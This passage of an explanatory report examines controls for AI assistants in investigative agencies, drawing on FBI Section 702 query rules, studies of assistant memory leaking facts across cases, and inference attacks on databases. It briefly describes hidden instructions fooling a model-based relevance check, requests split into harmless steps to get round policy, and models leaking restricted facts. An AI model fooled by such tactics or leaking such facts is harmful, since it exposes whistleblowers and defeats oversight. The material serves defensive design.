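| Prompt | Searches the model runs | Inside the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "Who approved the firm's March price increases?" | 3 | Yes. The increases are part of the suspected fraud. |
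| "What else did that manager approve last year?" | 8 | Partly. Approvals on the agency's contracts are inside, but approvals of staff leave are not. |
| "Is the manager in debt?" | 5 | Not yet. Nothing in the file suggests that the manager gained personally. |
| "Who else should we look at?" | 14, covering nine people | The prompt doesn't settle it. The answer depends on whom the model picks and why. |

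The third prompt could become legitimate within minutes if an email showed that a supplier had paid the manager, because the manager's debts would then be evidence of a motive and so fall within the matter. Software that checks only the prompt's wording can't distinguish the two cases.

The investigator could replace the fourth prompt with "Which other employees signed off on the March increases?" That version defines the group by the conduct under investigation. But investigators often ask the open version because they don't yet know who was involved, so an assistant that refused all open-ended questions of this kind would be much less useful.

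### The FBI's test for a search

The FBI has spent years arguing with a court about what counts as a search and when one is justified. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection includes Americans' messages. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the collection for a particular American.

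Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the law allows collection to continue until the surveillance court's latest yearly approval runs out, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. That approval ends on March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* As of early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law, and its members disagreed about whether searches for Americans should require a warrant. One federal district court has held that some of these searches do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Under that ruling, the government may still need a warrant to search for a message it lawfully holds.

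Under the FBI's rules, a search of this data must meet three conditions, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, sets out in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025):

- The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- Specific facts must suggest that the search is likely to find some.
- The search terms must avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

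The same test works for the fraud case if "foreign intelligence" becomes "evidence for this matter". The first prompt passes. The second fails the third condition because it is too broad, and the prompt about debt fails because no facts support it. Nobody can apply the test to "who else should we look at?" because the prompt contains no search terms.

### Opt-in, justification and approval

Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in searches by default, so staff often searched it without meaning to. A batch-search tool also let them run many searches under a single justification. Staff used it to look up more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

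The FBI made three main changes.

1. **Opt-in.** From mid-2021, a search left out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. The number of searches fell immediately, and most of the accidental ones stopped.
2. **Written justification.** From 2019, users had to justify a search for an American before reading the results, but they could pick a standard reason from a menu. The surveillance court doubted that a menu choice could supply specific facts, so the FBI switched to free text in late 2021. Some users still found ways to read results without writing anything. Since September 2023, they have had to write the justification before the search runs.
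3. **Prior approval.** From June 2021, an FBI attorney had to approve any batch job of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 any batch job at all. A law passed in April 2024 extended prior approval to every search for an American, except when someone's life or safety is at risk.

Justice Department lawyers then reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans from the year after that law passed. They found that 127 broke the rules, including 68 that failed the three-part test. In 37 of the 68, the user had mistyped the search term. Another 13 were too broad, nearly all because the user forgot to apply limits that an attorney had approved, such as restricting the search to one type of case. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

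The share of reviewed searches that failed the test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the law passed. In the reviews summarised by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.2%, then fell to 1.1% and 0.9%. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the lawyers' decisions about individual searches and didn't try to measure each reform's effect separately.

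An assistant could prevent most of the remaining errors by copying the approved name and limits straight into the search. The gate would still need to compare every search with what the attorney approved, because a model can change a name or drop a date range.

### Searches that nobody counted

The FBI's main system for this data had a filter for narrowing results. A user could see a list of people who had communicated with a surveillance target, pick one, and read that person's messages, which probably felt like sorting a spreadsheet.

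Justice Department lawyers learned about the filter in August 2024. They concluded that picking a person was a new search, with that person's account as the search term. If the person was American, the user needed a written justification and an attorney's approval. The system had required neither and hadn't recorded each use. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then restored it later that year after changing it to log each use as a search and show the usual prompts.

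The official counts of searches for Americans run from December to November.

| Twelve months ending in November | Search terms counted |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures count distinct search terms, so a hundred searches for one email address count once. The last three come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). It attributes the low 2025 figure largely to technical and policy controls and to staff being careful about the new rules. FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau's searches are "over 99 percent compliant", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which disputes the claim. The Justice Department's lawyers thought most of the filter searches, though not necessarily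 all, would have met the three-part test, because each narrowed an earlier search.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) objects that the 2024 count omits every search made with the filter, and that probably nobody will ever know the true number. It adds that the compliance rate can't be relied on either, because nobody audited those searches.

The objection is correct on both points. The decline may still be real, since opt-in and prior approval would probably both reduce searching. If staff used the filter in earlier years, those counts are also too low. But the published figures can't show how large the decline was. The lawyers' reassurance is also weaker than it sounds. Narrowing the results reduces how many messages the user reads, but it can turn a search about a foreign target into a search about one American, which needs its own reason.

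In March 2026, the court again objected to filtering tools, in a ruling that remains classified. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using another, similar filter, and the National Security Agency and the CIA also had such tools. The Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Daily Herald, that the government did not consider these features searches. If these reports are right, the 2025 count is also incomplete. The Justice Department was appealing the ruling in April, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing the New York Times. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on September 13, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.

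The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's standing alerts, which marked messages automatically, may also have involved searches. The FBI couldn't work out afterwards which markings came from alerts. An agency could have the same problem if its assistant runs tasks in the background and the log doesn't separate them from the investigator's own requests.

### What to approve and what to log

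An assistant can do the same thing as the FBI's filter without any special feature. Suppose the first prompt put ten emails in the context window, and the investigator then types "show me only what the sales assistant wrote". The model can answer from the emails already in its context, so the investigator can read one employee's messages without a new search of the index or a request to the gate.

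The four prompts in matter 26-0117 could therefore count as 4 events, 30 searches or, if each search returned ten passages, up to 300 passages.

| Unit | What a log of it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the investigator asked, including questions answered from earlier results | The names and terms the model chose |
| Generated search | Whom and what the model looked for, and in which database | Questions answered without a new search |
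| Record opened | Which text reached the model | Why the model needed it |

The log should record prompts, searches and retrieved passages, linked so that a reviewer can trace any passage back to the search that found it and the prompt that started the search. Storing these records costs little. When the agency publishes totals, it should state which unit it counted. In ODNI's examples, six searches of message contents count as three because they used only three different terms, while every search of metadata counts separately.

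Approval takes more time. If an attorney spent five minutes on each generated search, reviewing the searches from those four prompts would take two and a half hours. Approving only the prompts would be quicker, but the attorney would approve "who else should we look at?" without knowing which nine people it covered.

It would be better to approve searches by subject, where a subject is a person or organisation together with the question about them and the databases to search. A new subject would need a new approval, whether the software used the index, a filter or text already in the context window. Most approvals could be automatic. The supervisor lists the firms and the suspected conduct when the matter opens, and the first prompt falls within that list. For "who else should we look at?", the model could suggest names from the case file and show the record that led to each one. It would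 not look up anything more about those people until the investigator chose which to pursue and gave a reason.

The gate can then compare each generated search with the approved subjects. This works well for names and account numbers but less well for descriptions, because a search for "the person who complained in the March meeting" targets someone without naming them. Questions the model answers from its context window never reach the gate, so the software has to check the prompts too.

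The agency can require human approval only for searches of shared databases and searches on sensitive subjects. The FBI requires its deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists, among others, and some witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that requests had waited weeks or months. Such delays may be tolerable for a few unusual searches, but they would make an everyday assistant useless.

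### Request forms

A structured request form replaces the empty prompt box with fields for the subject, event, dates, databases and reason. The software can use these fields to limit every later search. If the investigator enters the firm's name and the month of March, the model can't retrieve last year's leave requests.

People can still give a false or lazy reason, as they can with Flock Safety's menu of offences. The surveillance court's doubts about the FBI's menu apply to any form that offers ready-made answers. A form also records only what the investigator knew before the search, so it needs an update whenever a new name turns up.

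Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses suggested that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline were discouraging searches, and they worried that staff were missing information about threats. However, none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were personally reluctant, and nobody has analysed the causes of the decline in searches. Since June 2023, one mid-sized FBI office has gone beyond the rules by requiring written reasons and attorney approval for every Section 702 search, including those for foreigners. Its attorneys said the work was manageable, and staff liked having a record to protect them.

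An assistant could reduce the paperwork by using the prompt to draft the form, which the investigator would then correct. But it should leave blank the fields that widen access, so that the investigator has to fill them in.

### A relevance check by a second model

A second model could compare each prompt and generated search with a description of the matter. It might flag a search about the manager's debt as unrelated to who approved a price. A check on names would miss that search because the manager is already an approved subject.

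The FBI's audit office has developed something similar, called Query Assistant. Users describe a planned search, and the tool rates the risk of breaking the rules as low, medium or high and explains why. It can also compare the search with past violations. The FBI planned to launch it in August 2025, too late for the Inspector General's review to measure any effect. Some witnesses feared that staff would abandon a proper search because the tool rated it high risk, instead of fixing the wording or asking an attorney.

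False alarms could easily outnumber real problems. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 searches fall outside the matter, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would catch 18 improper searches and miss 2, but also flag 49 proper ones. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and investigators would learn to ignore them.

Fraud investigations make this judgement harder because important evidence often looks irrelevant at first. Instructions hidden in records can mislead a model-based check, and so can a request split into harmless parts. Keeping retrieved records away from the second model removes one route for hidden instructions, but then the model can't see the supplier's payment that would justify asking about the manager's debts. Like any model working behind the gate, the check should only be able to hold a search back.

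### Caps on people or records

A cap stops one careless prompt from affecting hundreds of people, a risk illustrated by the FBI's batch jobs. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 through 2021 to these jobs, but found only two that failed the three-part test after attorneys began approving every job.

A cap on the number of people a request can cover does not prevent an improper search for one person. Someone can also stay under the cap by making several smaller requests, so the software needs to keep a running total for the session and the matter. If it counts only the people named in the prompt, it will count no one when a user asks, "Who else should we look at?"

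Large searches can be legitimate. The FBI's count more than tripled in 2021, mostly because of batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to compromise American infrastructure. In the fraud case, adding up 400 invoices is ordinary work and reveals little about anyone's private life, while looking up nine people in court records reveals a lot. The agency should therefore set a low cap on how many people can be looked up and a high one on business records, and let a supervisor raise either for a particular task.

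### Confirmation when the subject changes

The assistant could pause when a conversation reaches a new person and ask the investigator to confirm the search and give a reason. This resembles the FBI's opt-in and should work well against accidental searches and drift. An investigator who reaches a manager's brother after six reasonable questions may not have noticed how far the conversation has moved.

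Someone deliberately misusing the assistant would just confirm, and honest users could face constant interruptions because fraud cases are full of new names. Asking for confirmation only when the model is about to gather information about someone, rather than whenever a name appears, would avoid many of these interruptions.

A check triggered by new names would also miss "Is the manager in debt?", because the question changes the topic without introducing a new name. Detecting a change of topic takes another model, which would raise the same false alarms as the relevance check. A simpler trigger is a change of database. Here, the question about debt is the first to use the shared property and court records, and ordinary software can detect that reliably.

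Some searches outside the matter are still necessary, so the assistant should give the investigator a way to refer them to someone else. The FBI has a procedure for searches of Section 702 data that prosecutors need to meet their disclosure duties. An attorney approves the search, and technical staff run it and pass the results to the requester. ODNI counted 1,081 searches about Americans for this purpose in the year to November 2025, up from 113 the year before. An agency could use the same process to search for evidence that clears the manager.

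## What the assistant remembers after a matter closes

Memory is anything the assistant system keeps from one session and can use in a later one. A matter-scoped session deletes its working data when it ends, but assistants also keep text in places that the policy gate may never check.

Suppose the investigator opens a session on the whistleblower complaint, matter 26-0342, and asks for a summary. The assistant writes one and saves a note that the complaint about the March price increases came from someone in accounts who attended the pricing meeting. The next day, the investigator opens a session on the fraud matter, 26-0117, and asks whom to interview about the increases. The software adds the saved note to the prompt as background, and the assistant suggests the accounts employee who was at the March meeting, a description that fits only one person.

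The gate released only passages from 26-0117, the dummy-record tests passed, and the log lists no record from the complaint. If the suggestion goes into an interview plan in the fraud file, colleagues who aren't cleared for the complaint can read it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for stored text that a system has summarised and later reuses. Here, summarising removed the matter number, so the gate had no number to check.

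### Where a session leaves traces

Products differ, but these are the usual places.

| Trace | What it holds | Who can trigger its reuse | Does deleting the source record remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Questions and answers, sometimes with the retrieved passages | The user, or the assistant if it can search old conversations | No |
| Automatic user memory | Short facts the software has picked out about users and their work | The same user, in any later session, usually without asking | No |
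| Agents' notes and summaries | Findings and plans that an agent saved for itself or other agents | Any agent that can read the store, whoever it is working for | Only if the software tracks each note's sources |
| Cached answers and computations | A finished answer, or the model's intermediate calculations for a piece of text | Anyone whose request matches the stored one | Not until the entry expires |
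| Indexed copies of generated documents | Memos and reports the assistant drafted | Anyone whose search reaches the index | No, because the copy is a separate record |
| Model weights | Whatever the model retained from text used to train it | Anyone who uses the model | No, and removing it may require retraining |

Automatic user memory is the hardest kind to avoid triggering. Early versions searched for relevant memories, but *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) notes that many assistants now put memories in front of the current conversation instead. The investigator's note about the complaint would then enter the context window even if the user asked about holiday dates.

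A cache saves computing by reusing earlier work. If it finds answers by the wording of the question alone, a colleague on the fraud matter could ask who approved the price increases and get an answer the assistant wrote from the complaint. The software would return that answer without a search, so no request would reach the gate. The cache should match on the matter, the user's permissions and the versions of the records as well as the question.

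Caches can also fail in lower software layers that an agency's developers don't control. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT fault in which a cancelled request left data in a shared connection, and the next request to use that connection received another user's response. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards leaked for nine hours, although the application's own code was correct.

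Training can weaken privacy even if it uses no case records. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking training can make a model worse at judging which memories belong in a task. A model trained to be more helpful may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency should therefore repeat its memory tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

### Facts that turn up in the wrong task

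CIMemories tests whether a model uses the right memories for each task. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people and gave each an average of 147 personal facts about topics such as health, money and legal problems. The model saw all of a person's facts and wrote messages for about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, a task needed about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate to share.

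GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in which task, answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. They ran each task five times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
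| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's result builds up from small risks. After one task it had leaked 0.1% of the facts, and after 40 tasks 9.6%. Running every task five times raised this to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts in response to the same prompt. If a fact has probability p of leaking into any one answer, and answers are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once in n answers is

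1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a note about the whistleblower has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. An investigation can easily involve that many.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary, it leaked less but also left out more of what the task needed. The models were better at choosing a subject than at choosing details within it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need.

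That pattern is bad for related investigations, because a private fact such as a whistleblower's attendance at a pricing meeting can look very relevant to a fraud case about prices. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When one agent could see everyone's information, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task needed and 42.9% of facts that merely looked relevant.

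The people and facts in CIMemories are synthetic, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training aimed at this problem reduced leakage in a small Qwen model from about 26% to below 5% after 48 tasks. Even so, an agency can't accept a 5% leak rate for facts that identify a source.

### When two agents talk

An assistant may also use its memory while talking to another agent, such as one handling records requests at another agency. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to such conversations. One agent starts with a task and one person's memories. The other plays a role, such as landlord or psychiatrist, and has a different person's memories. Pairing the ten profiles across 49 tasks gave 4,410 conversations. The researchers tested seven models as the first agent and five as the second, all from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

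In six-turn conversations, models that shared more of what the task needed also leaked more. The first agent's average leakage ranged from about 1% of inappropriate facts for Llama 3.1 8B to about 4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. These rates look far lower than those in CIMemories mainly because they are averages for one conversation, while CIMemories counts every fact that leaked in any of a person's tasks.

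Without privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of inappropriate facts in one turn and 4.9% over six. Conversation length made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Within a six-turn conversation, most models leaked most in the first turn or two, so ending conversations early would have limited benefit. Instructions to protect privacy reduced leakage, while instructions to complete the task no matter what increased it by 39%.

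The two studies had different results for extended reasoning. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it reduced leaks in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the other study's conversations, the reasoning versions of two smaller Qwen models leaked slightly more than the ordinary ones. The differences were small and the settings differed, so an agency has little reason to rely on reasoning to keep matters separate.

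### Memory shared by several users

A team may want its agents to share what they learn, but sharing can let one person's information affect another's work even when no one attacks the system. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "unintentional cross-user contamination" in *No Attacker Needed*.

PiSAs measures this in 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each fact has a list of people who may see it and a label for whether the task needs it. In one set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, every user had an agent, and the agents passed messages to each other. Without a memory store, between 14.9% and 28.0% of restricted facts reached someone who shouldn't have them, depending on the privacy instructions. When each agent had a private store and access to a shared one, this rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

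The agents also found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the information they needed and leaked fewer inappropriate facts in their messages. An agency that monitored only the messages would conclude that memory had improved privacy. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) similarly found that audits of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of violations.

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether an assistant with shared memory also forgets information when told to. Several people talk to one assistant over about 220 messages, then ask it questions, only some of which they are entitled to have answered. Some questions are about information that someone has told the assistant to forget. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 in the office scenarios.

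| Memory design | Legitimate requests answered correctly | Access tests failed | Deletion tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Search of past messages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search with access policies added | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| A-MEM, a dedicated memory system | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% |
| Mem0, another dedicated system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

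Mem0 failed the fewest access tests, but it also answered fewer than half of the legitimate requests. Some systems disclosed the answer while refusing the request. In a medical scenario, A-MEM's supposedly redacted reply still revealed that a patient's chart concerned sexually transmitted infections. For the investigator, a reply that the assistant cannot discuss the accounts employee's complaint would be just as harmful.

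### Evidence for a task and what may persist

The assistant had to read the whistleblower's account to summarise it, but it didn't have to save the whistleblower's identity. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on this distinction, which separates evidence authority, or what an agent may inspect to do a task, from release authority, or what may persist in plans, summaries, memories and messages to other agents. "IR" stands for intermediate representation, a structured program that sits between the user's request and the software that carries it out.

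Suppose the investigator asks, in matter 26-0342, whether the complaint concerns the March price increases.

1. A small language model reads the request, but none of the records, and proposes what information the task needs. Here that is a single yes or no.
2. A compiler, which is ordinary software, turns the proposal into a program. The program lists each piece of information it may extract, its type, how many values to expect and which results may leave. The compiler rejects a program that tries to release a general container such as "message body".
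3. The software extracts the listed values from the records. Later steps can combine these values but can't go back to the records.
4. The software builds the saved item from scratch, using only the approved results. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it withholds that result.

The complaint's author, department and meeting dates can all help to answer the question, but only "yes" persists.

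Chen and colleagues prove two properties of programs that run as specified. Every fact in the saved item must come from something the program was authorised to use and release. And records that differ only in other ways must leave the same facts behind:

if C(O₁) = C(O₂), then A(O₁) = A(O₂)

The program extracts values from records for its approved results and saves a set of facts. If two complaints by different authors both concern the March increases, the program saves the same "yes" for each, so nobody can work out the author from it.

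The proofs assume that the program reflects what the user wanted and that the software extracts the right values. Chen and colleagues tested the whole system on 1,200 cases in three agent frameworks. A case succeeded only if the saved item contained everything the task required and nothing unauthorised.

| Method | Nothing unauthorised saved | Required results saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
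| Presidio, which removes personal data | 26.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| A version of FIDES | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Rebuilding the saved item from approved results accounted for most of the privacy improvement. Without that step, the share of cases in which the saved item contained nothing unauthorised fell from 99.6% to 34.9%. On these cases, a flat list of permitted fields scored the same as the more elaborate program structure, which is meant for requests that combine several values. On 300 such requests, the small model and the compiler produced the right program 194 times, and using a larger model raised this to 288.

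In a separate test on 493 sequences of agent actions, Purpose IR produced an action that was both private and helpful 77.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. Its privacy score in this test was 86.6%, lower than its near-perfect result on saved items.

Purpose IR suits short, well-defined answers such as a tracking number or an error code. An agency would have to add its own types, such as contract numbers and approval dates. A request to summarise the complaint would still be difficult because the useful content is hard to list in advance. Even with better summaries, if the investigator properly asks who made the complaint, the name is an approved result and may persist, so a separate control has to keep it out of the fraud matter.

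### Where a memory may be used

The simplest remedy is to turn memory off. Each session then starts empty, and the investigator can save useful work by filing a summary in the matter, where it gets a label and the gate can check it. This is inconvenient in a case that lasts two years. If filing is awkward, investigators will keep notes in a private document and paste them into every session.

With memory for each matter, the assistant keeps notes but loads them only in sessions on the same matter. The note about the accounts employee would be available the next time the investigator worked on 26-0342, but not in sessions on 26-0117. Pereyra argues for the same separation in law firms. Under current ethics rules, an agent that learns a fact on one matter and then works on another across an ethical wall has contaminated the second matter, so the wall has to cover the agent's stored context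 as well as its searches.

Separating memory by user is more common but doesn't solve this problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and others in which three methods each stopped disclosure between users: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner, and checking the owner of each returned item. The investigator owns the notes from both matters, so all three methods would still allow the assistant to retrieve the note.

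Sorting memories by subject is a weaker safeguard against leakage than withholding them. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reorganised the same memories into fixed subject areas and reduced leakage between areas in six of seven models. Choosing the areas to fit the memories reduced it in all seven. But the fraud case and the complaint share a subject, so subject areas would not separate their notes. The software should divide notes by matter number and leave the other matter's notes out of the context window.

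A third remedy is for the assistant to remember style preferences but not facts about the matter. It could learn that the investigator likes short paragraphs and dates written in full. Storing preferences as free text is risky because one such as "never name the accounts employee in fraud memos" reveals confidential facts. A menu of fixed settings avoids this. Style preferences are also personal. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents with shared memory sometimes applied another user's preferences, such as business-class flights, even though the prompt identified whose they were and described them as weak hints.

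The fourth remedy gives each stored item the labels of every record that contributed to it, as information-flow systems do for answers. These labels are important even within a single matter. A summary of the bank statements in 26-0117 should be unavailable in a session whose purpose excludes those statements, and notes from a lawyers-only document should be available only to the lawyers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, states that writing to shared memory must keep or narrow the permitted scope and never silently widen it.

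Labels work only if every route to the memory checks them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service from the company where several of the researchers work. MemClaw correctly traced all 50 test memories back through four steps of derivation to the agents that wrote them. However, an agent could retrieve a memory outside its permitted scope by requesting it by identification number, because that route checked only which customer the memory belonged to. The company fixed the fault during the study.

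An agency should keep a separate memory for each matter, use inherited labels on the notes within it, and use fixed settings for style. The system can then keep matters apart by comparing two numbers, and a mislabeled note can be exposed only to people already working on that matter.

Even when each case has its own workspace for files, as in Homeland Security Investigations' Athena, an assistant may keep a user profile that follows the investigator from one case to the next. Before buying an assistant, an agency should find out whether memory belongs to the user or the workspace, whether administrators can inspect it and turn it off, and whether deleting a file also deletes the notes made from it. To check whether memory follows the user, the agency can plant an invented fact in a file in one workspace and ask about it in another. It can then delete the file and ask again in the first workspace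 to see whether any notes survived.

### Deleting data and keeping records

When matter 26-0342 closes, the agency will want the assistant to stop using what it learned there, but the agency can't erase everything. US federal agencies may destroy official records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, and pending litigation can require them to keep material they would otherwise delete. Investigators' exchanges with AI tools are also subject to discovery, so deleting a note that would have helped clear a defendant could destroy evidence that prosecutors had to disclose.

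The agency can resolve most of this conflict by treating use and retention separately. When a matter closes, the software can remove the matter's notes from every store the assistant can reach and place one copy in a locked archive under the matter number. An official with separate authority can open the archive for an appeal, a records request or a search for evidence that helps the defence. The agency can delete duplicates, caches and temporary files, provided they contain nothing unique and no court has ordered their preservation.

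A session may well contain information that isn't recorded anywhere else. If an investigator uses the assistant to dictate an account of a witness's phone call and never files it, the conversation is the only record of the call, and automatic deletion would destroy it. Before a session's data expires, the software should list anything the investigator entered that isn't in the case file and ask whether to file it. It should keep the material until someone answers.

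Old versions of the assistant's stored notes matter for the same reason as old versions of records, so the archive should keep each version. The session log should record which notes entered the context window, with their version numbers.

Courts sometimes order an agency to destroy material, for example because the agency should never have collected it. Locking the material in an archive doesn't satisfy such an order, and neither does deleting only the original document. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured what an agent could still reveal after deletion and found that removing only the stored source text left information behind in material derived from it. Deletion methods that also dealt with the derived material eliminated the worst of what remained. The inherited labels help here because they identify which summaries came from the document that must be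 destroyed. GateMem's deletion tests can't confirm that the information is gone, because they check only whether the assistant reveals it, and a copy could survive in a cache or backup.

### What the investigator remembers

None of this affects the investigator, who read the complaint and knows who made it. They can type the employee's description into a session on 26-0117, and the software will mislabel it as a fact about the fraud matter. They can also use what they know to pick the right person to interview, without typing anything.

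Only a full wall, with different people on the two matters, prevents this. A wall is probably justified for a confidential complaint about a firm already under investigation, but the supervisor has to decide before the investigator opens the complaint.

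## When permitted records reveal what was not permitted

Even if a full wall keeps everyone who has read the whistleblower's complaint away from the fraud matter, someone who has never seen the complaint could still work out who made it from records in the fraud file alone.

Aggregation means combining permitted records so that they reveal something no single one does. Inference means working out a fact that no record states. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. Inference can work from a single record. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post that mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", which is enough to place its author in Melbourne. An agency's full staff directory is an example of aggregation without inference, because it can be more sensitive than any one entry even though reading it requires no deduction.

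### Forty employees and three records

Matter 26-0117 contains a price list that someone sent the agency anonymously. A footer shows it was printed on the printer in the firm's accounts office on the evening of March 12. The courier's label shows the sender handed it in at 6 pm the next day, in a city three hours away. An analyst who works only on the fraud matter asks the assistant who could have printed the list, because a court may want to know where it came from.

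The firm's office has 40 employees. Its staff records are in the fraud file because the agency wanted to know who was at work when prices changed. The assistant finds three records that are relevant to the question.

| Record | Employees it leaves on its own | Employees left when combined with the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Shift roster: who worked on the evening of March 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Door log: who entered the accounts office that day | 8 | 3 |
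| Leave record: who was off on March 13 | 5 | 1 |

The remaining employee is the whistleblower. The gate checked all three records and correctly released them, because they belong to an open matter and the analyst is assigned to it. Nothing from matter 26-0342 entered the context window.

None of these records comes close to identifying anyone on its own. But if the three facts were unrelated, an average of only 40 × 12/40 × 8/40 × 5/40 = 0.3 employees would match all three by chance. In a small office, a few ordinary records are often enough to single out one person. The assistant may also name someone who had nothing to do with the complaint, for example if the sender borrowed a colleague's badge.

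### Why checking each record is not enough

Tallam writes the general problem as a function. An agent makes authorised accesses to records d₁ to dⱼ and combines them into a result r:

f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

The gate has approved every input, but nobody has decided whether the person asking may have the result, r. This problem is older than AI, but language models make it harder because the function f is now a neural network, and nobody has specified what it will derive. The agent also chooses records as it works, and the person who receives the answer may not know which ones it used.

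A gate that checks one record at a time can't detect when permitted records together reveal something that was not permitted, because it makes the same decision about the leave record whether or not the analyst has already seen the roster and the door log. *Secure Databases* (1979) made this objection to the access controls of its day, which took no account of "a history of information already given out". Inherited labels don't help either, because the assistant's answer inherits the label 26-0117 from all three records and the analyst may read anything with that label.

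In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning treat inference controls as a separate kind of safeguard. Access controls regulate which data a person may read, and flow controls regulate where the data may go. Inference controls are meant to stop someone from deducing a confidential fact from a series of permitted answers.

Tallam cites evidence that individually harmless steps can together get round a policy. One attack split a legitimate request into such steps and broke security policy 71% of the time across 14 enterprise scenarios. In another experiment, agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to the people who had given them.

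### Subtracting one permitted total from another

Researchers first studied inference in statistical databases, which give counts and totals for groups but are supposed to keep individual records confidential. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that the obvious precaution, refusing questions about very small groups, almost never works.

Their example is a college database of 12 people that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Someone knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor and wants to find out her salary. A direct question covers one person, so the database refuses it. They instead ask for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of all women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. Both groups are within the allowed size, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

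The second group description is called a tracker. This type works only for a particular person, and the questioner has to know something about that person first. Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for everyone in the database:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

Here q is a total, C is the group the database blocks queries about, and T is the tracker. Suppose T is the men in the college. The men plus Dodd earn $119,000, the women (who already include Dodd) earn $90,000, and everyone together earns $194,000. The formula again gives $15,000.

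If a database of n people refuses queries about groups smaller than k, any group of 2k to n − 2k people can serve as a general tracker. In the college, that means any group of four to eight. Raising the minimum makes trackers harder to find, but Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, discusses adding random noise to the data. This suits a census, where small errors hardly affect the totals, but not a case file, because no court will accept a door log with random errors in it.

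### Compilations and mosaics

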